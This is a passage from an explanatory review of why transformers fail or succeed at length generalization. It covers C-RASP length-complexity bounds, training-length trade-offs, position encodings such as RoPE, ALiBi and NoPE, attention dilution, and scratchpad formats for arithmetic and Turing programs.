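The example has two x's, three y's and six lowercase z's, and its spaces are only for readability. The capital letters help the program check that every block has the right size. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Two layers of counting can check these conditions.

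Yang and colleagues combine such checks into one program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution of the whole equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. A computable bound on the length complexity would solve Hilbert's problem, because one could run the program on every string up to that length and see whether it accepts any.

Small changes to an equation can drastically change how long the training examples must be. The smallest solution of x² = 60y² + 1 with y above zero is x = 31, y = 4, so the letter for x² occurs 961 times in the encoding. For x² = 61y² + 1, the smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049, so the letter occurs more than 3 × 10¹⁸ times. All shorter training examples would be rejected strings, so a learner that prefers simple rules would learn to reject everything.

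This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, because those cover narrower classes. Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs have no constant offsets, so they cannot express a rule like "never more than four unclosed brackets". Izzo and colleagues require each layer's feed-forward part to respond gradually to changes in its input, but every known translation of C-RASP into a transformer needs abrupt jumps. Yang and colleagues suggest that exact equality tests depend on these jumps.

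Length complexity again has a computable bound when the network's precision is fixed. If a network spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. A network that rounds its attention weights can therefore count only up to some threshold, so it cannot perform the multiplication check, which requires comparing two counts that keep growing. Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity of such networks is at most exponential in a polynomial of their precision, width and depth.

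They also prove that training examples must sometimes be exponentially long in the number of bits, p. A one-layer network with p bits can implement the rule "accept strings with at least 2ᵖ a's", which rejects every shorter string, just as "reject everything" does. With 16 bits, the two rules first differ at length 65,536.

In experiments, trained transformers generalize well on MAJORITY, even though fixed-precision networks can count only to a threshold and so cannot compute it at every length. Rounding may not matter at the lengths tested, so the exponential result may not be the relevant one there, even though all real computers round. C-RASP describes the rules that networks appear to follow at those lengths, and the fixed-precision model describes what the same hardware would do on extremely long inputs.

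### One task and the worst case

The hardest pair of rules in a class determines the length complexity of the whole class. The pair with 2ᵖ a's doesn't show how long the training strings must be to distinguish MAJORITY from other rules, and most two-layer programs don't encode difficult equations. A class can therefore have an uncomputable bound even though many tasks in it need only short strings. Yang and colleagues offer their results as one reason why transformers fail at long enough lengths. This may be right, but explaining a particular failure this way would require showing that a different rule also fits that task's training data.

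Training on every string up to an exponential length requires a doubly exponential number of strings, because there are about 2ⁿ⁺¹ strings of up to n bits. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this number to a single exponential for one-layer C-RASP and for programs that count only to thresholds. They prove that whenever two such programs differ, they differ on a string with a short description, such as "a million a's, then b". A learner can therefore train on only the strings with short descriptions, although some of those strings are still very long.

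The bound on the number of examples helps explain a result on a limited version of PARITY, where the task is to accept strings with an even number of a's, up to a maximum of 2k. Unlike full PARITY, this task has a C-RASP program for every k, so the theory of the previous section predicts that transformers will generalize on it. In experiments they fail even at moderate k. The program has to list the accepted counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), so its size grows in proportion to k, and the bound grows exponentially with k. A program for "more than k a's" needs to contain only the number k. Its bound is polynomial in k, and networks generalized almost perfectly on that task.

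The comparison supports the RASP-L conjecture's condition that the program be short. The bound gives only a sufficient number of examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that the limited PARITY task needs exponentially many.

### More examples or longer ones

Most training sets are random samples that do not contain every string up to some length. Henry and colleagues prove a bound for this case that includes both the number of examples, N, and their maximum length, K. It covers fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers and no position encoding.

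The starting point is that two such networks agree on all strings if they agree on every string of up to C letters. The argument uses a hypothetical machine that reads a string alongside both networks and enters a permanent "disagree" state when their outputs first differ. Its other states record facts about the letters read so far, such as "an a has occurred, and later a b". Because the networks count only to thresholds, each of these facts stays true once it becomes true, so the machine never returns to a state it has left. In the shortest string that leads to "disagree", every letter moves the machine to a new state, because a letter that didn't could be removed. The machine can make at most C such moves, so this string has at most C letters.

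Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C and use the smaller result. One grows linearly with depth but exponentially with the number of vector entries per attention head. The other does not depend on width and equals the binomial coefficient "(rL + s) choose s", for L layers, an alphabet of s letters and a constant r that depends on the number format. If r were 1,000, C would be at most about two million for a two-layer network with a two-letter alphabet.

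Now suppose the training strings are random. Until the machine reaches a state it cannot leave, at least one of the s letters moves it forward, so each random letter does so with probability at least 1/s. The chance that it has finished after K letters is therefore at least

a_C(K) = probability that Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C

where Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K independent trials, each with probability 1/s. Among random strings that would eventually expose a disagreement, at least this fraction expose it within K letters. A network that fits the training data can thus hide only a limited amount of error for longer strings. With high probability, its error rate at every length limit from K upwards is at most

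constant / (N · a_C(K))

For two letters and C = 15, the values are:

| Maximum training length K | a_C(K) | Examples needed, compared with very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 32,768 times as many |
| 16 | 1/3,855 | 3,855 times as many |
| 20 | 0.021 | 48 times as many |
| 25 | 0.21 | 4.7 times as many |
| 30 | 0.57 | 1.7 times as many |

Doubling the string length from 15 to 30 letters reduces the required number of examples by a factor of about 18,750. Even with the longer strings, the total number of letters falls by a factor of about 9,400. Increasing the length beyond 30 can reduce the number of examples by at most another 43%. For a fixed total number of letters, the bound is lowest when strings are 35 to 40 letters long.

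These results are upper bounds, so actual errors could be much lower. But Henry and colleagues also prove that for some families of tasks and some input distributions, the expected error on long strings is at least another constant divided by N · a_C(K). In those cases, the trade-off between the length and number of training examples applies to the expected error itself, not just to the upper bound.

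The constant depends on how the learner chooses among networks that fit the training examples. Henry and colleagues mainly analyze "guess and check", which draws random weights until the network fits every example, and so favours functions that many weight settings compute. They build on *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), which uses the fact that a wide network can implement a narrow network's function in many ways. If a narrow network can compute the target, making the trained network ten times wider raises the main term about tenfold for guess and check, and about a hundredfold for a learner that may pick any network that fits the examples.

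Henry and colleagues then tested the predictions with ordinary gradient-based training on three kinds of task:

- detecting whether a string contains at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's
- detecting whether all k letters of an alphabet have appeared
- listing the letters that have followed the current letter earlier in the string

On all three tasks, larger values of k required both longer training strings and more of them. In tests at five times the training length, a set of longer training strings could replace a much larger set of short ones. The alphabet task with 15 letters shows why. If all letters are equally likely, only about one random 15-letter string in 335,000 contains the whole alphabet, compared with about 60% of 50-letter strings. Almost all the examples in a training set of short strings therefore have the answer no.

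The experiments included only runs with perfect training accuracy, as the theory assumes, so the results don't show how often training achieves this. The size of the trained network had little effect, less than the theory allows for. The theory's constants are extremely large at ordinary numerical precision, so it cannot yet predict the training length a particular model needs.

Other experiments also found that adding more examples doesn't help much when the examples are too short. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* reports that networks generalized on the same regular languages when the number of training strings rose from 10,000 to 100,000, with lengths still capped at 50. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of addition by Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit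 numbers. Training on 30 digits made it possible to generalize to 60, while adding data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

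## Experiments on position encodings and attention

A longer input contains positions and distances between tokens that never occurred in training, and it gives every attention head more tokens to attend to. Either change can make a network that handles short inputs correctly fail on long ones. Researchers have altered the position encoding and the attention formula to find out how much of the failure each causes.

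### How encodings fail past the training length

With a learned absolute encoding, as in GPT-3, a position that never occurs in training has either no vector or one that still has its random initial values. The original transformer uses sine and cosine functions that give every position a vector, but its layers have never processed vectors for positions beyond the training range.

ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

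score(i, j) = usual score − s · (i − j)

Each head has its own fixed slope s. The formula works at any distance, so nothing changes abruptly at the edge of the training range. However, it favors recent tokens. With s = 0.1, moving a token 100 places further back divides its weight relative to the others by about 22,000. The language model T5 instead looks up a learned adjustment for each distance and uses a single entry for all distances above 128 tokens.

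RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it. In a head with d dimensions, pair m turns by θₘ radians per token, where

θₘ = 10000^(−2m/d),  m = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

A query at position i therefore turns by iθₘ and a key at position j by jθₘ. Only the difference between the angles affects their product, so the pair contributes

a · cos(θₘ(i − j)) + b · sin(θₘ(i − j))

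to the attention score, where a and b depend on the content of the two tokens.

With 64 dimensions, RoPE's fastest-rotating pair of dimensions completes a full turn about every six tokens, while the slowest takes about 47,000. During training on 4,096 tokens, the fast pairs go through every angle many times, but the slowest pair never turns by more than 31 degrees, so its sine and cosine are never negative. At a distance of 16,000 tokens, it turns by 122 degrees and its cosine is negative. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) links RoPE's poor performance on longer inputs to such unseen negative values.

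An experiment on a single pair supports this explanation. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, let training adjust the rotation speeds and found that one pair came to supply most of the position signal. This pair took about 2.2 times the training length to complete a full turn. Within the training range it lowered the scores of distant tokens, but beyond that range its contribution changed sign and raised them. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, then rose sharply. Slowing only this pair prevented the sharp rise. Ordinary RoPE models spread the signal over several pairs, so their failures are harder to trace.

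A network with no position encoding (NoPE) can also produce position signals outside the range seen in training. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) shows how the causal mask can supply an exact position. If a head gives equal weight to all t tokens so far, and the value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, its output is 1/t, which the feed-forward network can convert into t. However, the outputs get closer together as t grows. Those for positions 50 and 51 differ by 0.0004, and those for positions 500 and 501 by only 0.000004.

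### Comparisons of standard encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained networks with five position encoding setups on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and PARITY. On most tasks, they trained on inputs of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. Most networks were almost perfect within the training range, whatever their encoding. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, with T5's method close behind. ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and the sine and cosine encoding ranked poorly. NoPE's top rank doesn't necessarily mean that its accuracy was high.

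This result seems to contradict the experiments of Huang and colleagues, in which absolute encodings did better than NoPE, but the two groups trained their absolute encodings differently. Kazemnejad and colleagues used only the first positions in training, so the later ones were new at test time, while Huang and colleagues trained on all of them. When all positions appear in training, an absolute encoding is more useful than the weak signal that NoPE gets from the mask.

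In a larger test, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three language models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code, using a context of 1,024 tokens. They then measured perplexity with longer contexts. For files of 2,500 to 2,750 tokens, the results were:

| Context in tokens | RoPE | ALiBi | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.55 | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| 1,200 | 3.30 | 2.68 | 2.53 |
| 1,400 | 120 | 2.58 | 2.37 |
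| 1,600 | 503 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| 1,800 | 622 | 12.4 | 25.7 |
| 2,048 | 676 | 37.7 | 115 |

RoPE failed first, but ALiBi and NoPE also failed before the context reached twice the training length. Unseen rotation angles cannot explain the ALiBi and NoPE failures, because neither method uses rotations.

### Randomized positions

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a network on large position numbers without long inputs. For an input of five tokens, the method draws five random numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sorts them. The tokens might get positions 17, 402, 911, 1,350 and 1,988. These numbers preserve the tokens' order, but the gap between two positions no longer shows how many tokens lie between them.

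They trained networks on lengths up to 40 and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Randomization raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average across 15 tasks, but the gains varied widely. On the tasks below, chance is 50%:

| Task | Best standard encoding | Randomized relative encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing symbol in a repeated string | 56.5% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 62.3% | 95.1% |
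| Repeat a string | 52.8% | 75.1% |
| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Binary multiplication | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| PARITY | 51.9% | 52.2% |

Each figure comes from the best of 30 runs, so a typical run would do worse. Unfamiliar positions explain most of the failure on the first two tasks and almost none of it on PARITY. That agrees with the theory that PARITY has no short program for a transformer to learn, whatever positions it is trained on. Ruoss and colleagues used networks without a causal mask, so their results for networks with no position encoding are not comparable with those of Kazemnejad and colleagues.

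*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) describes a later variant that draws positions from a continuous range instead of a fixed set of whole numbers. The paper reports better performance on length generalization tasks and standard tests of common sense.

### Giving matching digits the same position

Randomized positions helped only a little with addition. To add two numbers, a network must match the digits that belong in the same column. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that this matching is harder for transformers than the addition itself. They and another group removed the difficulty by giving digits of equal place value the same position number.

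Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, do this for sums such as 653 + 49 = 702. They add zeros to make the lengths match and write the answer backwards, with the units first:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The numbering starts at a random value in training, here 6, so that short sums also train the high position numbers.

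To write the next digit of the answer, the network needs the two digits whose position number is one lower than that of the current token. The equals sign has position number 9, so the network needs the digits with position number 8, which are 3 and 9. Their sum is 12, so it writes 2. The next digit depends on the 5 and the 4, and on whether the units column produced a carry. The network can compute the carry from the tokens with position number 8, because a column produces a carry exactly when its two digits add up to more than its digit in the answer. Since 3 + 9 is more than 2, there is a carry, and 5 + 4 + 1 gives 0 with another carry.

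All these steps compare position numbers that are equal or differ by one, whether the numbers being added have three digits or 200. With ordinary numbering, the distance from an answer digit to the digits it depends on changes with the column and the length of the numbers being added. Position coupling therefore turns addition, which has no C-RASP program, into a task that local comparisons can solve. Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with two heads can add numbers whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the token vectors. Their trained networks showed attention patterns similar to those in the proof.

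Cho and colleagues trained one-layer networks on sums of up to 30 digits. The networks reached a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits, where an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135. However, for each run they selected the version of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, which means that long inputs influenced the result.

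In the same experiments, networks with NoPE and networks with absolute positions that started at a random number also failed to generalize. The random start trains all the position vectors, so untrained vectors cannot be the only obstacle to generalizing on addition. Networks with six layers did slightly worse than shallower ones, possibly because they learned shortcuts that work only within the training range.

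McLeish and colleagues call their version Abacus embeddings. They write all numbers with the units first and count positions from the start of each number, so equal place values again share a position. They trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on longer ones, up to 100 digits. Average accuracy was 92.9% with a standard design and 99.1% with a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. In training, the count started anywhere from 1 to 100, so training covered positions up to 119. This range limits how far the method can generalize.

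Both methods work because the designer supplies part of the algorithm. The network still has to learn to add digits and handle carries, but not which digits belong together. Their success suggests that earlier networks failed at addition largely because they could not line up the digits. It doesn't show that a transformer would learn to line them up without this help.

McLeish and colleagues tested Abacus on sorting, using networks trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus scored 68.6%, compared with 55.3% for FIRE, a learned relative encoding. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, Abacus scored only 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%. Numbering the digits helps a network compare longer numbers, but it provides no information about a number's place in a longer list.

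Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, builds most of long multiplication into the layout of the input. A grid contains the product of every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so each further step involves only neighboring cells. A 321-parameter network that updates each cell from its neighbors was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and correctly multiplied all the tested pairs of 4,096-bit numbers.

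Transformers given the same grid also learned to predict a single update perfectly but failed when they had to apply the update repeatedly on larger grids, so lining up the input correctly was not enough. Wei attributes the failure to softmax, the formula that converts attention scores into weights, because the weights depend on the number of cells in the grid.

### Attention spread over more tokens

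Suppose a head needs one particular token and gives it a score 5 higher than every other token's. Among n tokens, its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

If an attention head scores the right token 5 points higher than every other token before the softmax, that token receives 75% of the attention among 50 tokens, 23% among 500 and 3% among 5,000. The head still ranks the right token first, but at the two longer lengths its output is mostly an average of irrelevant tokens. This happens even if the network has learned the right rule and every position appeared in training.

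In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Petar Veličković and colleagues point out that attention heads can focus sharply on inputs like those in training, yet language models still struggle with tasks as simple as finding the smallest item when the input is larger. If the difference between attention scores has an upper limit, the largest attention weight approaches zero as tokens are added. Larger score differences in training therefore delay this failure but don't prevent it.

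A related problem affects heads that average over many tokens. According to *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025), attention outputs vary less from one input to another as inputs get longer. For example, the share of ones in a random string typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points at 50 bits, but by only 0.7 points at 5,000 bits. On longer inputs, later layers therefore receive values from a narrower range than in training. The effect was still pronounced in the leading language models of 2025.

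Ruoss and colleagues name weaker focus as a cause of failure that randomized positions don't address, and cite work by David Chiang and Peter Cholak from 2022. Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. If this scaling leaves an advantage of 5 unchanged at 50 tokens, the weights become:

| Number of tokens | Without scaling | With scaling |
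|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 75% |
| 500 | 23% | 85% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 91% |

The remedy works only if the original advantage is large enough. In this example, if the advantage is below about 3.9, the weight still shrinks, but more slowly. Scaling also magnifies accidental differences between scores, which could harm a head that needs to average evenly, such as one that computes MAJORITY.

### Stretching RoPE to longer contexts

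Position interpolation adapts a RoPE model to texts longer than those it trained on by compressing its positions. If the model trained on 4,000 tokens and has to read 16,000, interpolation divides every distance by four. A token 12,000 places back gets the rotation the model learned for 3,000, so the compressed distances stay within the range it trained on. But neighboring tokens are now a quarter of a place apart, and the model has more trouble telling them apart.

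*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) describes a tradeoff between range and resolution. A pair of dimensions that rotates by θ radians per token can order distances without ambiguity up to π/θ tokens, or half a turn. The smallest distance it can detect is also proportional to 1/θ, so dividing θ by four makes both the usable range and the smallest detectable distance four times as large.

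One paper argues that training favors the fastest rotation whose usable range covers the distances that matter. If the relevant information lies within W tokens, the best speed is π/W. The experiments trained networks on sequences made of blocks, with block lengths B from 32 to 2,048 tokens. The average rotation speed was close to 3.02/B, near the predicted value of about 3.14/B. A model trained on short-range dependencies thus learns to rely on fine distinctions between positions, which interpolation blurs.

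Interpolation can also change which rule a network follows. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on lists of eight item-label pairs, in which the correct label always belonged to the fifth pair. The network could fit this data by using either the pair in the middle or the pair at a fixed distance from the end. On lists of 16 pairs, it attended to the pair at the same distance from the end as before. With interpolation by a factor of two, it attended to the middle pair instead. Interpolation can therefore help or hurt, depending on which rule the task requires.

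Ordinary text is closer to the case where stretching helps. Wu and colleagues measured how much information tokens carry about each other at different distances, using tokenizers that split text into larger or smaller pieces. The patterns looked similar at each scale, which may explain why interpolation works reasonably well for natural language.

Newer methods try to preserve detail at short distances. NTK-aware scaling slows the slow rotations further but leaves the fast ones almost unchanged. YaRN treats each group of frequencies differently and also adjusts the attention scores to counter the loss of focus. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact positions for the nearest 2,048 tokens and lets more distant tokens share positions in groups. When a model trained on 32,000 tokens reads 128,000, each group contains four tokens.

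Tang and colleagues tested these methods on the Qwen3 models using RULER, a set of retrieval, tracking and question-answering tasks. Over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 73.1% without changes, 78.5% with YaRN and 86.7% with Jet-Long. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, YaRN lowered the average score from 60.9% to 53.0%. A fixed amount of stretching can lower accuracy on short inputs by more than it raises accuracy on long ones.

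### Periodic rotations and layers without positions

Any scheme that gives each token a new position index eventually uses indices outside the training range. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026) avoids this by reusing indices. Most layers in its models can attend only to the latest 256 tokens, and the position indices in these layers restart every 256 tokens. The other layers have no position encoding and can attend to the whole text.

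Restarting the count gives the wrong distance between tokens on opposite sides of a restart, so two neighbors may appear to be 255 places apart. The harmonic version removes these errors by using rotations that complete a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, so a restart doesn't change any angle.

Huo and Li trained small models on sequences of 768 tokens and tested them on sequences of about 16,000. The harmonic version had a perplexity of 7.15 on held-out text, compared with 62.9 for standard RoPE and 20.7 for RoPE with YaRN. It also identified a five-digit key hidden in English text in 100% of trials, while standard RoPE did so in 13%, about the same as chance.

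However, Huo and Li's explanation for standard RoPE's failure in this experiment, that the model encountered absolute angles it never saw in training, should not apply. These angles cancel out in the attention score, as the paper's own formula shows, and a window of 256 tokens contains no unfamiliar distances. Rounding errors or another implementation detail may have caused the failure. The results support combining local layers with layers that have no position encoding, but they don't establish why the periodic version did better.

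Some released models already use such combinations. Tang and colleagues mention Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 as one model with NoPE in its hybrid layers.

Another approach is to remove part of the position encoding after pretraining. Karypis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yui Oka and colleagues, which found that models lose little performance when the slowest RoPE rotations are switched off at test time. These rotations barely change within the training range, so the model makes little use of them for position, and they are the ones that reach new angles on longer inputs. When Karypis and colleagues made the rotation speeds trainable in their own models, training similarly slowed the slowest rotations almost to a stop.

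### Long texts and long calculations

A model can reach low perplexity on a long text without using all of it, since the last few sentences often contain most of the information needed to predict the next word. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chi and colleagues that reproduced ALiBi's good perplexity on long texts by hiding all tokens beyond a fixed distance from the model. But a model that ignores distant text could not add two long numbers or copy a long string.

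To find a hidden key, the model needs access to distant text but has to search successfully only once. The key also stands out from its surroundings, so the model can find it by content and hardly needs its exact position. To add two 100-digit numbers, the model has to find the right pair of digits 100 times, and each digit is identical to about ten others in the same number.

Wu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, which has a context of 4,096 tokens, with and without interpolation. They filled the context with short arithmetic problems, with numbers of one to five digits, and checked the answers at lengths up to 16,000 tokens. Without interpolation, the model did well up to its training length and failed beyond it. With interpolation, it got some answers right at greater lengths, but its accuracy fell at every length, including those it had handled well before.

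Perplexity made the results look better than accuracy did, because interpolation could lower perplexity even when few answers were correct. At 16,000 tokens, the perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 expected from guessing at random among the ten digits. The problems were no longer than before and needed nothing from the distant text, so the model failed at calculations it could do in a shorter context.

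## Experiments on scratchpads and repeated layers

A 12-layer transformer applies 12 layers before it produces a token, whether it has to follow three swaps or three hundred, and better position signals don't change that. If it first writes 100 intermediate tokens, each of them passes through all 12 layers and becomes input for the next, so the answer can depend on a chain of about 1,200 layers. Running the same 12 layers 100 times before producing a token gives a chain of the same length. With either method, the network has to learn from short training examples a step that it can repeat more times than it did in training.

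### Early scratchpad experiments

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad for transformers in *Show Your Work*. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on sums of numbers with up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit sums, models that gave only the answer failed completely, while those that wrote out each column and its carry did better, with accuracy rising with model size. Nye and colleagues also expected written steps to limit the build-up of small numerical errors, because writing a result as a token rounds it to one of a fixed set of symbols.

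A year later, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that scratchpads helped much less on other tasks. They fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models on PARITY, with strings of up to about 20 bits, and on short programs that assign truth values to variables. Models that answered without a scratchpad were almost perfect at the training lengths but got rapidly worse on longer inputs. A model with 64 billion parameters did no better on those than one with 244 million.

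To check whether unfamiliar positions caused the failure, Anil and colleagues fixed the length at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, the direct model scored 100% on new strings in the same range and no better than chance on strings with fewer or more ones. It had seen every position in training, so it must have learned a rule other than the correct one. Anil and colleagues suggest that it counted the ones and learned a separate answer for each count, which would not help it with counts it had not seen.

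Fine-tuning on scratchpads that recorded the parity after every bit led to a similar drop in accuracy. When the input was too long, the model made mistakes even in the first few steps, which it got right on short inputs. Anil and colleagues then padded all inputs and scratchpads to the same number of tokens and kept each step at a constant distance from the bit it needed. This helped, but accuracy still fell on longer strings. They concluded that the extra bits interfered with the model's attention.

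They got much better results by showing a pretrained 128-billion-parameter model a few worked examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. They described PARITY as a series of coin flips, such as "(4) Then Williams flips", and the worked solutions had one line per flip. From examples of about four flips, the model could write correct solutions for 20 flips. When they also fine-tuned the model on prompts with worked examples, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the solutions got longer.

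The wording of these prompts may explain part of the improvement. Each flip had its own number and a person's name, which appeared in both the question and the solution, so the model could find the next flip by matching them. Strings of bare bits have no such labels. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on coin flips without worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy on the longest problems below that of the original model. On the variable-assignment task, where the pretrained model was already weak, worked examples made little difference to the fine-tuned models.

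### Formats that make a step easier to repeat

Small changes in how a problem is written can greatly change what the network has to compute. The sum 4999 + 5000 begins with a 9, but 4999 + 5001 begins with a 1, so a network that writes the leading digit first has to work out every carry before it starts. If it writes the units first, each digit depends only on one column and one carry. Ruoqi Shen and colleagues tested reversed digits and random spaces in 2023. According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, their models reached 12-digit sums after training on 10 digits.

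Signpost tokens, which earlier work calls index hints, help the network find the right column. With them, 47 + 25 = 72 becomes

a4 b7 + a2 b5 = a7 b2

To calculate the digit after b in the answer, the network finds the earlier digits that follow a b. Signposts such as b mark these matching digits in the text, while position coupling marks them through the position encoding.

Even with a suitable format, a network can learn the number of steps along with the steps themselves. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* shows this with a task where networks read 24 arrows between 24 points and had to decide whether a path connected two of the points. The scratchpad listed the points along the path. The networks followed six arrows in training and twelve in testing, while the input stayed the same size. They quickly reached perfect accuracy on six-step problems but failed on twelve-step ones.

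The paper's remedy is the inductive scratchpad. When the network writes a new step, it can see only the question and the latest step, and the position numbers restart so that the latest step always begins at the same place. If Q is the question and sₖ is step k, the network has to learn a single function g:

sₖ = g(Q, sₖ₋₁)

With an inductive scratchpad, step 12 has the same form for the network as step 6, and the trained networks could solve the twelve-step problems. Networks trained on PARITY with up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. On addition, networks generalized from 10 digits to 18 when the input had random spaces between digits, and from 4 to 26 with a less natural layout that shifted the numbers at each step. The method requires a designer to decide what each step should record, because the network can't access the contents of earlier steps.

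Models can also shorten their own notes. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by trying numbers and backtracking. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the text passed a certain length. Larger models handled longer notes, but raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

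Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a format that works for any algorithm. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. Each state of the tape is a copy of the previous one with a small change, so a network that can copy long strings might learn to execute any program. In this format, the scratchpad for 2568 + 317 is:

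```
2568+317
256i+31h(1,5)
25g+3b(0,85)
2f+d(0,885)
c+^(0,2885)
2885
```

The letters a to j replace the digits 0 to 9 in the column that the network is working on. In the second line, i and h are 8 and 7, which add to 15, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and the result so far, 5. The next line drops those two digits and marks the next column.

Hou and colleagues combined this format with a position scheme designed for copying. Some attention heads attend only to the nearest one to six tokens, while others attend to the full context but get no position signal. The team trained models on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on 100-digit numbers. Accuracy was 98% for addition and about 97% for multiplication by a one-digit or three-digit number. If errors were independent across about 100 lines, 98% accuracy would mean each line was correct about 99.98% of the time.

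Hou and colleagues' networks probably copy by matching the last few tokens, much as an induction head does, so repeated sequences could mislead them. The test numbers were random, and only about 4.5% of random 100-digit numbers contain the same run of five digits twice, so the high accuracy may not extend to highly repetitive numbers, such as a one followed by 99 zeros. Their proof that transformers can execute Turing programs also excludes repeated sequences.

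To test whether the method works for any algorithm, they trained networks on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The networks predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than in training. But this test covered only one step at a time, so it doesn't show that the networks could run a whole program.

### Which scratchpads can work at every length

Transformers with a scratchpad are Turing-complete in theory, meaning they can carry out any computation with suitable weights and enough steps. Brösamle and Eckstein prove a version of this for ordinary attention at low numerical precision, with depth and width that grow slowly with the number of steps. They caution that such proofs do not show whether training will produce these weights.

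Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study how much of this power remains if a transformer must learn from short scratchpads and generalize to longer ones. They extend Huang and colleagues' idealized learner, and C-RASP programs, from single answers to scratchpads. With a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings, every decision problem that has a C-RASP scratchpad lies in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, each computing "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. Transformers without a scratchpad are already limited to TC⁰, so a scratchpad doesn't take them beyond it under these conditions if they must also generalize to longer scratchpads.

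The proof again divides the work between Alice, who has the input, and Bob, who writes the scratchpad. A C-RASP program gets information about the input mainly through a fixed number of counts. If it uses three counts and the input has 100 tokens, Alice can send Bob only about a million possible messages. Everything Bob writes afterwards, however long, depends only on her message. A circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the input, so the whole circuit stays within TC⁰.

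PARITY is in TC⁰, but two other problems probably are not: evaluating a nested formula of true and false values, and tracking five objects through a series of swaps (called S5). For problems outside TC⁰, the theory predicts failure only in the same limited sense as Huang and colleagues' theorem, so a model could still succeed at twice the training length.

Two familiar obstacles cause the limit. To simulate a Turing machine, the network has to find a particular cell of the tape, which is as hard as copying a string with repeated symbols. It also has to find the latest symbol written in that cell, which is the memory-cell problem. Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by giving every cell its own signpost token, using more signposts for larger problems.

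They solve the memory-cell problem by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts with a, and the scratchpad lists three changes to it: a→b, b→a and a→b. Two changes go into b and one goes out, so the balance for b is 1. For a, the starting symbol counts as 1, one change goes in and two go out, so the balance is 0. The cell therefore contains b, which the network can work out by counting, without finding the latest entry. A list of plain values wouldn't allow this, because "b, a, b" and "b, b, a" contain the same letters but end differently.

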